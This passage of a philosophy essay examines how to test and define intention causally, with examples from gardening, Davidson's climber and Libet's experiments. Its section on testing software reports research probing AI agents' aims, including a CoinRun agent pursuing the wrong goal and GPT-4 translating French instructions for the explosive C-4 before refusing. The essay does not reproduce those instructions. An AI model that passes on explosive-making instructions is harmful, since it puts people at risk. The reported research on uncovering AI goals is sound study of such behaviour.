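so she waters. Now her brother installs a drip line and tells her that the plants will grow whatever she does. Watering is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and leaving the can in the shed is worth 10, so she stops, and her stated aim passes the test. Watering also makes the path wet, but a guarantee that the path would be wet anyway would not stop her, so wetting the path is only a side effect.

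The test can also assume that the plants will die whether or not Alice waters them. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) quotes a passage in which Anscombe observes that you can contradict an intention either by saying that the result will happen whether or not the person acts, or by saying that it won't happen even if she does. If blight is certain to kill the plants, watering is worth −2 and not watering is worth 0, so Alice again stops.

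Suppose next that the neighbours can see into the garden, and that Alice likes them to think well of her. Being seen watering is worth 3 to her because it earns their good opinion. The neighbours can't see her watering when she isn't, so the guarantee in the table below is of their good opinion instead.

| What is guaranteed | Watering | Not watering | Does she water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | Yes |
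| Growth | 11 | 10 | Yes |
| The neighbours' good opinion | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Both | 11 | 13 | No |

Alice keeps watering if only growth or only the neighbours' good opinion is guaranteed, but she stops if both are. Her declared aim was therefore true but incomplete, because she also waters for the neighbours' good opinion. She would even water the blighted plants, since watering them has a value of 1 and not watering them has a value of 0. An observer who tested only guaranteed growth and blighted plants might conclude that she had lied about her aim.

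The test can miss a weak motive. If the neighbours' good opinion were worth 1 instead of 3, guaranteeing growth would be enough to stop her, because stopping would be worth 10 and continuing only 9. Nothing in her behaviour would then reveal that she cared what they thought.

### From the test to a definition

The formal version goes back to Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper he wrote with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. They take a structural causal model in which one variable is the agent's action. They add the agent's probabilities for the ways the world might be, and a utility for each way it might turn out. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables O if O is part of some set O′ such that

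- an alternative action would be at least as good as *a*, in expected utility, if the variables in O′ took the values that *a* would have given them;
- no smaller set within O′ has this property.

Fixing growth at the value watering would have given it differs slightly from guaranteeing growth, because watered plants grow only nine times in ten. With growth fixed this way and no neighbours, watering is worth 7 and not watering is worth 9. With the neighbours, watering is worth 10. Not watering is worth 9 if only growth is fixed, 6 if only the good opinion is fixed and 12 if both are. The smallest set of variables that must be fixed to make her stop watering therefore contains both, so she intends to affect each of them. Under a simpler definition that fixed one variable at a time, she would intend to affect neither. The second condition excludes the wet path from the set.

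The test's result depends on which alternatives the modeller compares with the action. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job. If the modeller compares his choice with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if the comparison is with the other job, he intends only to impress her. This seems right, since "Why are you working?" and "Why are you working there?" have different answers. A declared aim can therefore fail the test merely because the speaker and the investigator had different alternatives in mind.

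The choice of variables also matters. A student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying has a utility of −1, and the grades and the job are worth 10 each. Fixing the grades also fixes the job, so the smallest set contains only the grades, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get a job. The paper's remedy is to add a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which always has the same value as her grades. That gives the intuitive answer, but it is worrying that a modeller can change what the student counts as intending by adding a variable that carries no new information.

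### Intending an outcome one cannot affect

A gardener can intend to affect whether the plants grow without intending that they grow. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether he lives, but if he dies, she did not intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular value of a variable if she intends to affect the variable, the value is a possible result of her action, and no other possible value has a higher expected utility.

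Ward and colleagues show that this addition gives wrong results. Suppose that one summer in fifty, freak weather produces prize-winning plants whatever Alice does. Under the addition, she intends prize-winning growth because it is the best possible value, even though she can't influence it, and she doesn't intend ordinary growth, even though that is her reason for watering. Their own example is a recommendation algorithm that chooses videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm but one it can't bring about.

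Their repair is to fix an outcome only in particular settings, where a setting is one complete assignment of values to the background factors. They use a structural causal influence model, which is a structural causal model with some variables marked as decisions and others as utilities. (With several decision-makers it becomes a causal game, but they restrict themselves to a single decision.) An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if

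- the outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, and the setting to a set of settings, such that some alternative policy would be at least as good if those outcomes, in those settings, were as the agent's actual policy would make them;
- no smaller sets would do.

In this example, Alice gardens for a hundred summers, and watering never harms the plants. In 30 summers they grow whether or not she waters, in 10 they die either way, and in 60 they grow only if she waters. Fixing growth in the first 30 changes nothing, so the requirement that sets be as small as possible excludes those summers. She intentionally causes growth in the 60 summers when the plants need her watering to grow.

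This leads to the theorem that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then the agent's decision is an actual cause of that outcome, in Halpern's sense, in the agent's own model of the world. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in a setting, then fixing the outcome there would have made no difference, and the setting would not have been in the smallest set. So in every setting in that set, the outcome must depend on the decision.

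The qualifier "in the agent's own model" matters because that model can be wrong. Alice may water a cactus because she believes this will make it flower, when it would have flowered anyway. The theorem is also about the step from her decision to the growth. It does not show that an intention caused the decision, which is what people dispute when they ask whether Alice watered because of what she intended.

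The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose that in some summers a neighbour would have watered the plants if Alice hadn't. Her watering is still an actual cause of the growth in those summers, just as Ruth's promise caused her ride although her sister was ready to hide the car keys. But the plants would have grown under either policy, so by this definition Alice didn't intentionally cause their growth. That is hard to accept, because she meant to grow the plants and did so by watering them, and the neighbour's readiness to step in doesn't seem to change that.

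### Testing software

Nobody can read off a program's utilities as easily as I made up Alice's.

Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version of their definition that doesn't use utilities. An investigator fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so.

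They apply it first to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right and collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of one program, the program carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not its aim, or at least not a sufficient one. A program trained with coins in many places changed course.

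Ward and colleagues then turn to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A user writes that he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, it recommends an aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him medical help. In another exchange, they tell GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It hints at a long yellow fruit. It stops hinting if the user has already said "banana", but continues if he has said "apple". When they add that the user must say "monkey" first and ask for its reasoning, GPT-4 writes that it needs to get "monkey" before "banana". Its behaviour fits this declared aim, since it moves on once the user says "monkey".

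These are single exchanges, and one shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refuses when the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4. The behavioural definition counts any change in behaviour, whatever the reason, so taken literally it implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name made avoiding harm weigh more heavily against being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, which makes it a fat-handed intervention of the kind Eronen describes.

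### Whether the test needs causes at all

A second paper, *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024), proposes a similar test but holds that intentions "are not causes, and cannot be modeled as such". To find out whether athletes train to win medals, Compagno would ban some of them from competitions and see whether they train less. He calls this interference, because it acts on an effect of training instead of a cause. It is meant to rule out three kinds of rival aim. People who seem to train to be fit may really want a later effect (such as a longer life), an earlier one (such as losing weight), or one on a separate causal branch (such as medals). Alice might likewise want tomatoes, moist soil or the neighbours' approval.

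Compagno has two main arguments against treating intentions as causes. First, a cause produces all its effects alike, but a smoker aims at the pleasure and not the lung damage. Second, causes precede their effects, but an action's aim comes after it. He therefore adds an operator, *want*, to Pearl's *do*. A model in which people light fires for warmth applies *do* to the fire and *want* to the heat, and predicts that they won't light a fire in a warm room, however dark it is.

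Neither argument seems decisive. Alice stopped watering because of a belief she already had about the plants, and she would have gone on if her brother had installed the drip line secretly. That belief came before the watering and can be an ordinary cause of it, so the plants' future growth doesn't have to be the cause. As for selectivity, a desire for pleasure can cause someone to smoke, and the smoking then causes both the pleasure and the damage. The guaranteed-outcome test doesn't force anyone to accept Compagno's view, though his approach has the advantage of not assuming that people maximise utility.

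Compagno and Zennaro develop it into what they call an intentional intervention, which sets a variable according to what would have happened to the agent's goal if the agent had done nothing, rather than to a constant. They make two copies of a causal model with the same background factors. In the first copy, the agent does nothing. The agent looks at the goal variable there and sets the chosen variable in the second copy, which an investigator observes. Since arrows between the copies run only from the first to the second, there is no cycle.

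In the example, a room's temperature depends on the weather and on a heater, which don't affect each other. In the simulation, the weather is 0 if cold and 1 if mild, the heater is 0 if off and 1 if on, and the temperature is their sum plus negligible noise. The agent turns the heater on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5, and off if not.

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Temperature without the agent | Heater with the agent | Temperature with the agent |
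|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Off | 0 | On | 1 |
| Cold | On | 1 | Off | 0 |
| Mild | Off | 1 | Off | 1 |
| Mild | On | 2 | Off | 1 |

Without the agent, the heater is on equally often in cold and mild weather. With the agent, it is on half the time in cold weather and never in mild weather. Compagno and Zennaro sampled 10,000 cases and detected that the heater's state depends on the weather, which the original graph rules out. They treat this dependence as a sign that an agent has intervened.

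The second row is odd because the agent switches off a heater that was keeping the room warm. A rule that left the heater alone when the room was warm enough would avoid this and still make the heater depend on the weather. A more serious difficulty, as they acknowledge, is that such a dependence can also mean the graph was wrong. A thermostat would also produce this dependence, though it has no aim in the sense that Alice does.

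They also simulate a smoker. Removing the lung damage leaves the amount of smoking unchanged, and removing the pleasure reduces it, so they conclude that the smoker's aim is pleasure. But their simulated smoker smokes whenever pleasure would be above a threshold. If someone guaranteed a high level of pleasure without cigarettes, this smoker would smoke every time, whereas a person who smoked only for pleasure would have no reason to. Evidence that behaviour responds to an outcome is therefore weaker than evidence that the agent acts to bring it about.

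### How much she wanted it

These definitions all give a yes or a no, but Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, propose that people use the word as a matter of degree. On their account, the more something depended causally on how much someone wanted it, the more people judge that she did it intentionally. Her desire must affect the outcome through a decision she makes, so a king hasn't built a bridge intentionally if his advisers read his wishes from a brain sensor and build it without asking him.

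This suggests changing the value that Alice puts on growth rather than growth itself. Without the neighbours, she waters only if growth is worth more than about 3.3 to her. If she stopped caring about it, she would stop watering, and the probability of growth would fall from 0.9 to 0.3. With the neighbours watching, she would water even if growth were worth nothing to her, so the probability would stay at 0.9. A strict but-for test would then imply that her wanting growth made no difference. Quillien and German can avoid this conclusion because they rely on theories of causal judgment in which people consider a range of alternatives, including some where the neighbours are away.

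In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien uses the same idea to explain why people deny that a novice marksman hit a target intentionally when he hit it by a fluke. The marksman's desire led to the hit, but would not have done so if circumstances had been slightly different. In Quillien's experiments, people who denied that a lucky outcome was intentional also tended to deny that it happened because the agent wanted it. This is good evidence about the ordinary concept of intentional action, but it can't settle whether Alice's desire caused her action, since people's causal judgments may be mistaken.

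A different graded account, by Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, uses only a record of an agent's actions and surroundings. It scores behaviour on five measures from information theory:

- *conflict*, or how uncertain the next action is, given the surroundings;
- *control*, or how far the agent acts despite cues that made the action less likely;
- *memory*, or how much past actions reveal about the next one;
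- *endogeny*, which is high when no single event predicts the next action;
- *complexity*, or how much events predict together beyond what they predict separately.

No single measure is enough. For example, someone who chooses by rolling a die scores high on conflict without intending any particular choice. Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested the account on data. Even if it works, it will be of limited use for checking declarations, because it measures how intentional behaviour is without identifying the aim. It would also give the same scores to any two causal models that produce the same record.

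### What Alice's sentence adds

None of the calculations about Alice includes a variable for what she says. Watering is worth 7, against 3 for the alternative, whether or not she explains herself. The guaranteed-outcome test compares the content of her declaration with the pattern of her choices, so she can pass it even if the declaration had no effect.

Alice can also pass the test if her declaration had a large effect. Suppose that growth was at first worth only 3 to her. Watering was then worth 0.7 and not watering 0.9, so she left the plants alone. Then she told a friend that she was going to make them grow, and the prospect of embarrassment if she failed raised the value of growth to 10. She now waters, and would stop if growth were guaranteed, just as she would if she had valued growth at 10 all along. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator would have to change whether Alice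 makes the declaration and see whether she still waters.

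## Davidson's climber: an intention that reaches its object by accident

Alice wants her plants to grow and also wants her neighbours to think well of her. She might know that watering the plants would satisfy both wants, yet water them for the sake of only one. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), that only causation can account for the difference between having a reason and acting for that reason.

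Davidson calls a favourable attitude together with a belief a "primary reason". Alice's wish for growth and her belief that watering will produce it make up one primary reason, and her wish for approval and her belief that watering will win it make up another. Each shows what she found attractive about watering. But a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. On Davidson's account, Alice waters for the sake of growth only if the first reason causes her to water.

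At the time, many philosophers thought that reasons couldn't be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of the kneeling. Some of them thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver approaching a turn raises his arm, knowing that he ought to signal and that this is the way to do it. Davidson replies that this doesn't tell us why he raised it, since all of it would still be true if he had raised his arm to wave to a friend.

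Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that this argument rests on the lack of an alternative. It would fail if someone could explain the "because" in another way.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where an answer gives a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person didn't know he was doing the thing. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* gives the example of a man who sprays grass killer on his lawn, thinking it is weed killer. He can give a reason for spraying the lawn, but if asked why he is spraying grass killer, he can only say that he didn't know he was. He is therefore spraying the lawn intentionally, but not spraying grass killer intentionally. The question also fails to apply to the jerk a body sometimes gives on falling asleep, and to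 an action for which the person can offer only a cause, as when someone knocks a cup off a table because something startled him. It still applies when the answer is "for no particular reason", just as the question of how much money you have in your pocket still applies when the answer is "none".

Richter, in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, summarises Anscombe's view as that an intention is an aspect of the act, not an earlier event that causes it. Anscombe also denies that calling an action intentional mentions an extra feature that was present when the person acted. When we say that someone acted out of love of truth, we are interpreting his action, and she thinks we misread the motive if we look for something that pushed him.

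She also holds that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. Her example is a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective's list doesn't match it, the mistake is in the list. Alice's knowledge that she is watering the plants to make them grow is like the shopper's list. People usually discover causes by observation, so it can seem odd that Alice knows the cause of her own action without it.

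It is unclear how far this knowledge is independent of observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* objects that sensations from muscles and joints surely help to tell us how our bodies are moving. Anscombe denies only that we rely on sensations we could describe separately from the movement. But someone who sees a goldfinch doesn't infer that it is there from visual impressions they could describe separately either, and they are still observing it.

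Melden and others also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. We can't say what an intention to water the plants is without mentioning watering the plants. The two therefore seem too closely connected in meaning for one to cause the other, just as being a bachelor doesn't cause anyone to be unmarried.

### One event, several descriptions

Davidson replies that causation relates events, whereas logical connections hold between descriptions of them. If A caused B, then "the cause of B" correctly describes A, and "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Equally, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's paper may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, though those two descriptions suggest no connection.

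An action can also have several descriptions. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. For Davidson this is one action, and the person's wish for light explains it when it is described as turning on the light, but not when it is described as alerting the prowler. "She watered because she wanted to water" has some content, though it sounds empty. It rules out her having merely spilled the can, and she could also show the want in other ways, such as disappointment when the tap runs dry.

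This seems to me a complete answer to the argument from meaning, but Davidson's answer about self-knowledge is less complete. He accepts that people usually know their reasons without evidence, but says they can be wrong. A man who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led him to do it. Davidson adds that induction isn't the only way to learn that one thing caused another. As Speaks observes, this gives us no reason to think that such knowledge is impossible, but it doesn't explain how anyone acquires it.

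The case of Charles is also a difficulty for Anscombe. According to Singh, she thinks that a person's own understanding of an action determines his reason for it, so he can't have a reason that he would recognise "if only he knew it". She must then say that an unacknowledged motive was at most a cause and never the poisoner's reason. But she doesn't simply take people at their word. One of her examples is a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and says that he was only doing his job. If the poisoning was his means to some end, he can't disown it by saying this. Even so, to avoid causes she has to rule out sincere mistakes about one's reasons, which is a serious weakness.

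### The thought that loosened his grip

Davidson noted in 1963 that his conditions might not be sufficient for acting on a reason, and by 1973 he had examples showing that they were not. In one, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, a man tries to kill someone by shooting at him and misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman's desire and belief led to the death he wanted, but it is hard to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

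The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the agent's plan. The gunman's plan involved a bullet but no pigs. This may deal with accidents in the outside world, but in Davidson's second example the accident happens inside the agent. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hand loosens, and the man falls. The climber never chose to let go, and he didn't do it intentionally.

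The fall depends on the climber's want, since without it he would have kept calm and held on. A mechanism also connects the want to the fall, through fear and the muscles of his hand. This is all the evidence normally needed to establish a causal claim, and the want did cause the fall, but not in the way that wants cause people to act on them.

Adding an intention to the causal chain doesn't help either. Davidson considers adding that the climber's want and belief make him want to loosen his hold, but replies that we would still have to ask how this further want caused his hold to loosen. Even if the climber had decided to let go after counting to ten, horror at his decision might make his hand open at three, before he meant to let go.

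The guaranteed-outcome test that Alice passed also gives the wrong result in this example. If the climber learns that a helicopter is about to lift the other man off the rope, he will stop thinking about letting go, so his grip will hold. His behaviour would change in the same way if he had been about to drop the man on purpose.

Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action for the action to count as done for a reason. Anscombe went further and argued that, whatever causal connection someone discovered, we could always ask whether the agent had acted for the sake of the end.

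### Closing the gap, and steering

One repair is to forbid intermediate steps. Myles Brand required that there be "no causal space" between the mental antecedent and the start of the bodily process that leads to the movement. This condition excludes Davidson's case, because the climber's fear comes between his want and the first nerve signal to his hand. But it would not exclude a case in which the climber's intention set off the tremor directly, without fear.

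Keil (2001) describes another problem for Brand's requirement, a dilemma, in *How Do We Ever Get Up?* If we identify the mental antecedent by its content, as an intention to let go, it can occur without any movement following, because the climber may change his mind or a nerve may fail. If we identify it as whatever mental event directly causes the movement, we have learned almost nothing. Keil quotes William James on getting out of bed on a freezing morning. James's resolution has no effect for some time, and then his mind wanders from the cold and he finds that he is up. Keil concludes that an intention can cause a movement without being sufficient for it, so there is no missing link to find. This view of causation is sensible, but it doesn't tell us which chains are deviant.

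On Alfred Mele's version of directness, an intention must trigger and sustain a movement without first producing another action that controls it. Suppose a woman uses her right hand to push her paralysed left arm across a table. Her intention guides the left arm throughout, but only through the pushing, so the arm's movement does not meet Mele's requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that ordinary arm movements may fail this test too, because contracting the muscles is arguably an earlier action that causes the arm to move. Some philosophers avoid this problem by counting the whole process, including the muscle contractions, as the action.

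Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the person guides a movement while it is happening, and that it was a mistake to look so hard at what happens beforehand. This fits the climber well. If the rope snagged on his glove, a man who was letting go on purpose would shake it free, whereas the unnerved man would do nothing or would grab the rope. Some movements, such as a flick of the fingers, are over too quickly to correct, so guidance may have to include a readiness to correct that the agent has no time to use.

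The harder question is who guides the movement. *Two ways to understand causality in agency* (Stout, 2007) discusses an example from Robert Audi in which Tom intends to look at his watch to cut short a conversation. Ann, who likes to think that she makes people do what they would have done anyway, presses some buttons, and Tom, noticing nothing, looks at his watch just when and how he intended to. His movement is guided throughout, but by Ann rather than by him.

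### Matching the movement to the plan

A third proposal is that the movement must be sensitive to what the agent intends, so that a different intention would have led to a correspondingly different movement. This condition is meant to distinguish a climber who is unnerved by any thought of easing the load from one whose hand is under control.

| What he means to do | Controlled hand | Unnerved hand |
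|---|---|---|
| Keep hold | Keeps hold | Keeps hold |
| Let out one metre of rope | Lets out one metre | Lets go |
| Let go | Lets go | Lets go |

Letting go deliberately and letting go from nerves differ only in the middle row. Comparing a climber who meant to let go with one who meant to keep hold would not reveal this difference. Sensitivity is the most promising of the three repairs because it explains what is accidental about the fall. The unnerved climber's hand opened as he had imagined, but it would have opened just as wide if he had imagined something else.

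Christopher Peacocke, who favoured this approach, raised a problem case in which a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and decides to stimulate her nerves to produce exactly the movement she intends. The movement matches her intention, and if she had intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one instead. Yet Peacocke denied that the movement is her action, since it didn't originate with her. He therefore ruled out any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions.

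This excludes too much, as *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues with an example from John Bishop. An assistant intentionally holds together the two ends of a wire that connects a patient's nerves. Her arm wouldn't move without him, but he seems to be doing no more than a nerve does, and the patient moves her own arm.

Bishop tried to separate the two cases by feedback. When a person moves, signals about the position of her limbs normally return to her brain. The patient receives these signals when the assistant holds the wire, but in the other case the neurophysiologist receives them, so Bishop required that any feedback go to the agent. *Agential Systems* objects that the neurophysiologist, who already relays the patient's intention, could relay the feedback to the patient as well. A patient might even meet all of Bishop's conditions by luck, if her feedback came from mirrors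 and false images that happened to match her arm's movement.

Philosophers disagree about how much such cases prove. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, reports that Brand thought a second agent in the chain always prevents the first from acting, while Bishop thought it only sometimes does. Bishop thought it does in Peacocke's case because how the body moves is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist", even if she adopts a policy of doing what the patient intends. Buckareff adds that the result would be the same if the neurophysiologist had programmed a machine to carry out her plans.

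The assistant can only block the patient's movement, whereas the neurophysiologist can replace it with another. This difference may matter, but if the assistant could also replace the movement by swapping the first wire for a second, and never did, the patient would still seem to move her own arm. I am less confident that Peacocke's patient isn't acting than I am about the climber. After ten years with a faithful neurophysiologist, she might well describe the arrangement as a slow nerve.

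### Whether any causal theory can exclude accidents

Each repair adds a condition to the same basic theory, and each has a counterexample. In *Actions and Accidents* (2015), the philosopher David Horst argues that this is no coincidence. When people act intentionally, it is no accident that they do what they intend. The standard causal theory treats an intention as a cause like any other, and causes in general don't represent their effects. The match between what the climber's intention represents and what his hand does is therefore a further fact, and adding more conditions of the same sort won't make the match any less accidental. Horst proposes instead that an intention is a special kind of cause that essentially represents its effect.

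The idea has a precedent in Anscombe, who borrowed from Aquinas the description of practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands". She meant "cause" in the sense of a form, or organising principle, as when the plan of a house makes separate acts of hammering into the building of a house. Horst still treats the intention as a cause of what happens, so he can accept Davidson's argument about acting for one reason and not another.

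I doubt that the standard theory is as inadequate as Horst claims. If every intention a person might form would lead to the matching movement, then it is no accident that this one did, even if he came to be wired that way by accident. Suppose a surgeon reconnects a patient's nerves at random and happens to get them all right. When the patient later waves to his wife, he is surely waving intentionally. Horst's alternative is also incomplete, since it still needs an account of what makes an intention a cause of this special kind. Removing the causal link may not avoid the problem either, because Singh cites an argument by Sarah Paul that non-causal theories face deviant cases of their own.

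Stout agrees that the usual theory overlooks how an effect comes about. In his example, the wind blows open a window, the window hits the button of a tumble dryer, and the dryer dries the washing. The wind caused the washing to be dry, but it didn't dry it. On his account, an agent acts intentionally if the result is part of the working of a certain kind of mechanism in the agent. Given the agent's aims and assumptions, this mechanism characteristically produces whatever should happen for that result to come about. If the post box has moved, such a mechanism takes a person with a letter to the new location. Stout leaves open what makes a mechanism the agent's own, so Ann and her buttons remain a problem for him.

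### What the right kind of mechanism adds to a model

Let W be 1 if the climber wants to be rid of the other man, N be 1 if he is unnerved, and G be 1 if his grip loosens. For the unnerved climber,

N = W

G = N

For a climber who lets go on purpose, let C be 1 if he chooses to do so. Then

C = W

G = C

The models are identical except for one letter, and applying do(W = 0) saves the man on the rope in both. Labelling one middle variable "fear" and the other "choice" records the difference but doesn't explain it.

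A causal model's variables and equations can capture much of the difference that Stout thinks no network of arrows could show. His reason is that each arrow would have to stand for a different sort of process. In the revised model, P replaces W and represents the climber's plan, with a value for each row of the table, and M represents what his hand does. For the controlled hand, M = P. For the unnerved hand, M = "keep hold" if P = "keep hold", and M = "let go" otherwise. Setting P to "let out one metre" therefore gives different results in the two models. To represent guidance, a modeller can add variables for a snag in the rope, what the climber feels of it, and his next movement, each with its own time so that the graph has no cycle. An investigator could then introduce a snag and see whether the hand corrects for it.

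The prosthetic cases are harder to capture, because M = P also holds when the neurophysiologist is faithful. A larger model could include her decisions, but the modeller would still need a principle for deciding which variables belong to the patient.

A declaration can also lead to the declared result by a deviant route. Suppose Alice tells her neighbours she will water the tomatoes. They come out to watch, which makes her hands shake, and as she passes the tomatoes she drops the can and soaks them. If she had said nothing, the tomatoes would have stayed dry. A test that only compared declaring with not declaring would therefore show that her declaration made a difference, and what she declared would match what happened. But if she had said she would water the roses and had taken the same path round the garden, she would still have soaked the tomatoes. To discover this, an investigator would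 have to vary what Alice says as well as whether she says anything.

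## Libet's wrist movements and trials of if-then plans

Researchers studying real people, unlike philosophers inventing examples, have to find out whether someone had an intention and whether it came early enough to affect what they did. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet tried to time people's intentions to flex a wrist, and found that their brains began preparing for the movement before they were aware of intending it. Some scientists have concluded that conscious intentions never cause actions. Much of the evidence against that conclusion comes from trials in which psychologists randomly assigned some people to plan when and where they would do something, such as exercise, and then checked whether more of them did it than people who weren't assigned to plan.

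### Half a second before the wrist moves

In Libet's experiments, as Mele describes them in *Free Will and Science*, participants flexed their right wrists whenever they wished while watching a spot go round a clock face in a little under three seconds. After each flex, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of what Libet variously called a decision, an intention, an urge or a wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and another sensor detected the first activity in the muscle. A single scalp recording is too noisy to show much, so Libet averaged the recordings from at least forty flexes for each participant. The averages showed a gradual build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that began well before the reported time of awareness.

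| Time before the muscle becomes active | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1,050 ms | Build-up begins, if the participant planned the flex in advance |
| 550 ms | Build-up begins, if the participant flexed spontaneously |
| 200 ms | Average reported time of awareness |
| 150 ms | The same, after Libet's correction for errors in timing sensations |
| 50 ms | Point after which, Libet thought, nothing can stop the movement |

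Libet concluded that the brain had "decided" to move about a third of a second before the person knew it. He thought the person could still consciously veto the movement between 150 and 50 ms before it happened.

Later experiments found even earlier signs of a decision. *Psychological Epiphenomenalism* (Mathieson, 2024) describes how Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, up to ten seconds before the person was aware of deciding. Their predictions were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the scans revealed only a slight leaning towards one button. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman used electrodes inside the brain to predict, 700 ms ahead and with 80 per cent accuracy, decisions to press a key.

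### Whether the intention comes too late

The psychologists Roediger, Goode and Zaromb wrote in 2008 that a conscious intention clearly can't cause an action if a neural event that correlates with the action comes before the intention. Mele replies that an event can be a cause even if something earlier caused it. A burning fuse causes a firecracker to explode, even though someone lit the fuse first.

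This shows that the argument is invalid, but not that a conscious intention is like a fuse. Libet's timings fit two arrangements:

brain activity → conscious intention → movement

conscious intention ← brain activity → movement

In the lower graph, the brain activity causes both the intention and the movement, and the intention has no effect on the movement. Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2011), in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?*, call this the steam whistle hypothesis, after the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley's comparison to a locomotive. The whistle reveals something about what is happening in the engine but doesn't help move the train.

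A more accurate clock wouldn't help to choose between the fuse and the whistle, because in both the intention comes between the brain activity and the movement. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to prevent the conscious intention while leaving the earlier brain activity unchanged, and see whether the wrist still moved. Libet only recorded what happened, as Ruth's colleague did with her tally.

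Mathieson endorses an argument by the philosopher Bradford Stockdale that Libet's method presupposes what the sceptics deny. Participants can report when they became aware of an intention only if the awareness causes the report. A sceptic can answer that some unconscious process causes both the awareness and the report, which would be another fork. Mathieson objects that nobody has produced evidence of such a process. The objection is reasonable, but the argument gives the sceptics' opponents only limited help, because awareness might cause people to say where the spot was and still have no effect on their wrist movements.

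### What the early activity might be

The build-up at 550 ms casts the most doubt on whether the conscious intention causes the movement if the build-up is itself the decision to move. Mele gives several reasons to doubt that it is. The computer saved a recording only when the muscle became active, so nobody knows how often the same early activity occurred and then faded without a movement. Some participants reported suppressing urges to move, but the computer kept no record of the brain activity before those urges.

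Reaction times also suggest that the decision comes later. Haggard and Magno asked people watching the same kind of clock to press a button as soon as they heard a signal, and the muscle became active an average of 231 ms after the signal. If the signal produced an intention to press, that intention took less than 231 ms to activate the muscle. It would be strange if an intention to flex took more than twice as long. An intention formed about 200 ms before the flex fits much better, and Libet's participants said they became aware of their intention at about that time.

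One could object that people in reaction-time experiments don't form a new intention at the signal, because they already intend to press when they hear it, and hearing it is enough to make them press. Mele replies that Libet's participants may likewise have intended from the start to flex when they noticed an urge. The conscious urge would then be their signal and one of the causes of the flex.

Mele took part in a Libet-style experiment and waited for an urge that never came, so he started silently saying "now!" to himself and flexing his wrist straight after. He regards each "now!" as a self-command that expressed a conscious decision, though he did not know what made him say it at that moment rather than another. His report suggests that participants in these experiments may be timing quite different things, but it can't show that the silent word caused his wrist to move.

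In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and two colleagues proposed that the early build-up may be mostly noise. In their model, a quantity x represents activity that favours moving, and the movement begins when x crosses a threshold. From one moment to the next,

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))·Δt + c·√Δt·ξ

Here I is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and c sets the size of the random fluctuations ξ. The push alone isn't enough to bring x to the threshold, so the timing of the movement depends on when the fluctuations carry x over it. An experimenter who lines up forty recordings at the moment of movement has picked out forty occasions when x was unusually high. Their average will slope upwards towards that moment even if no decision was made when the rise began.

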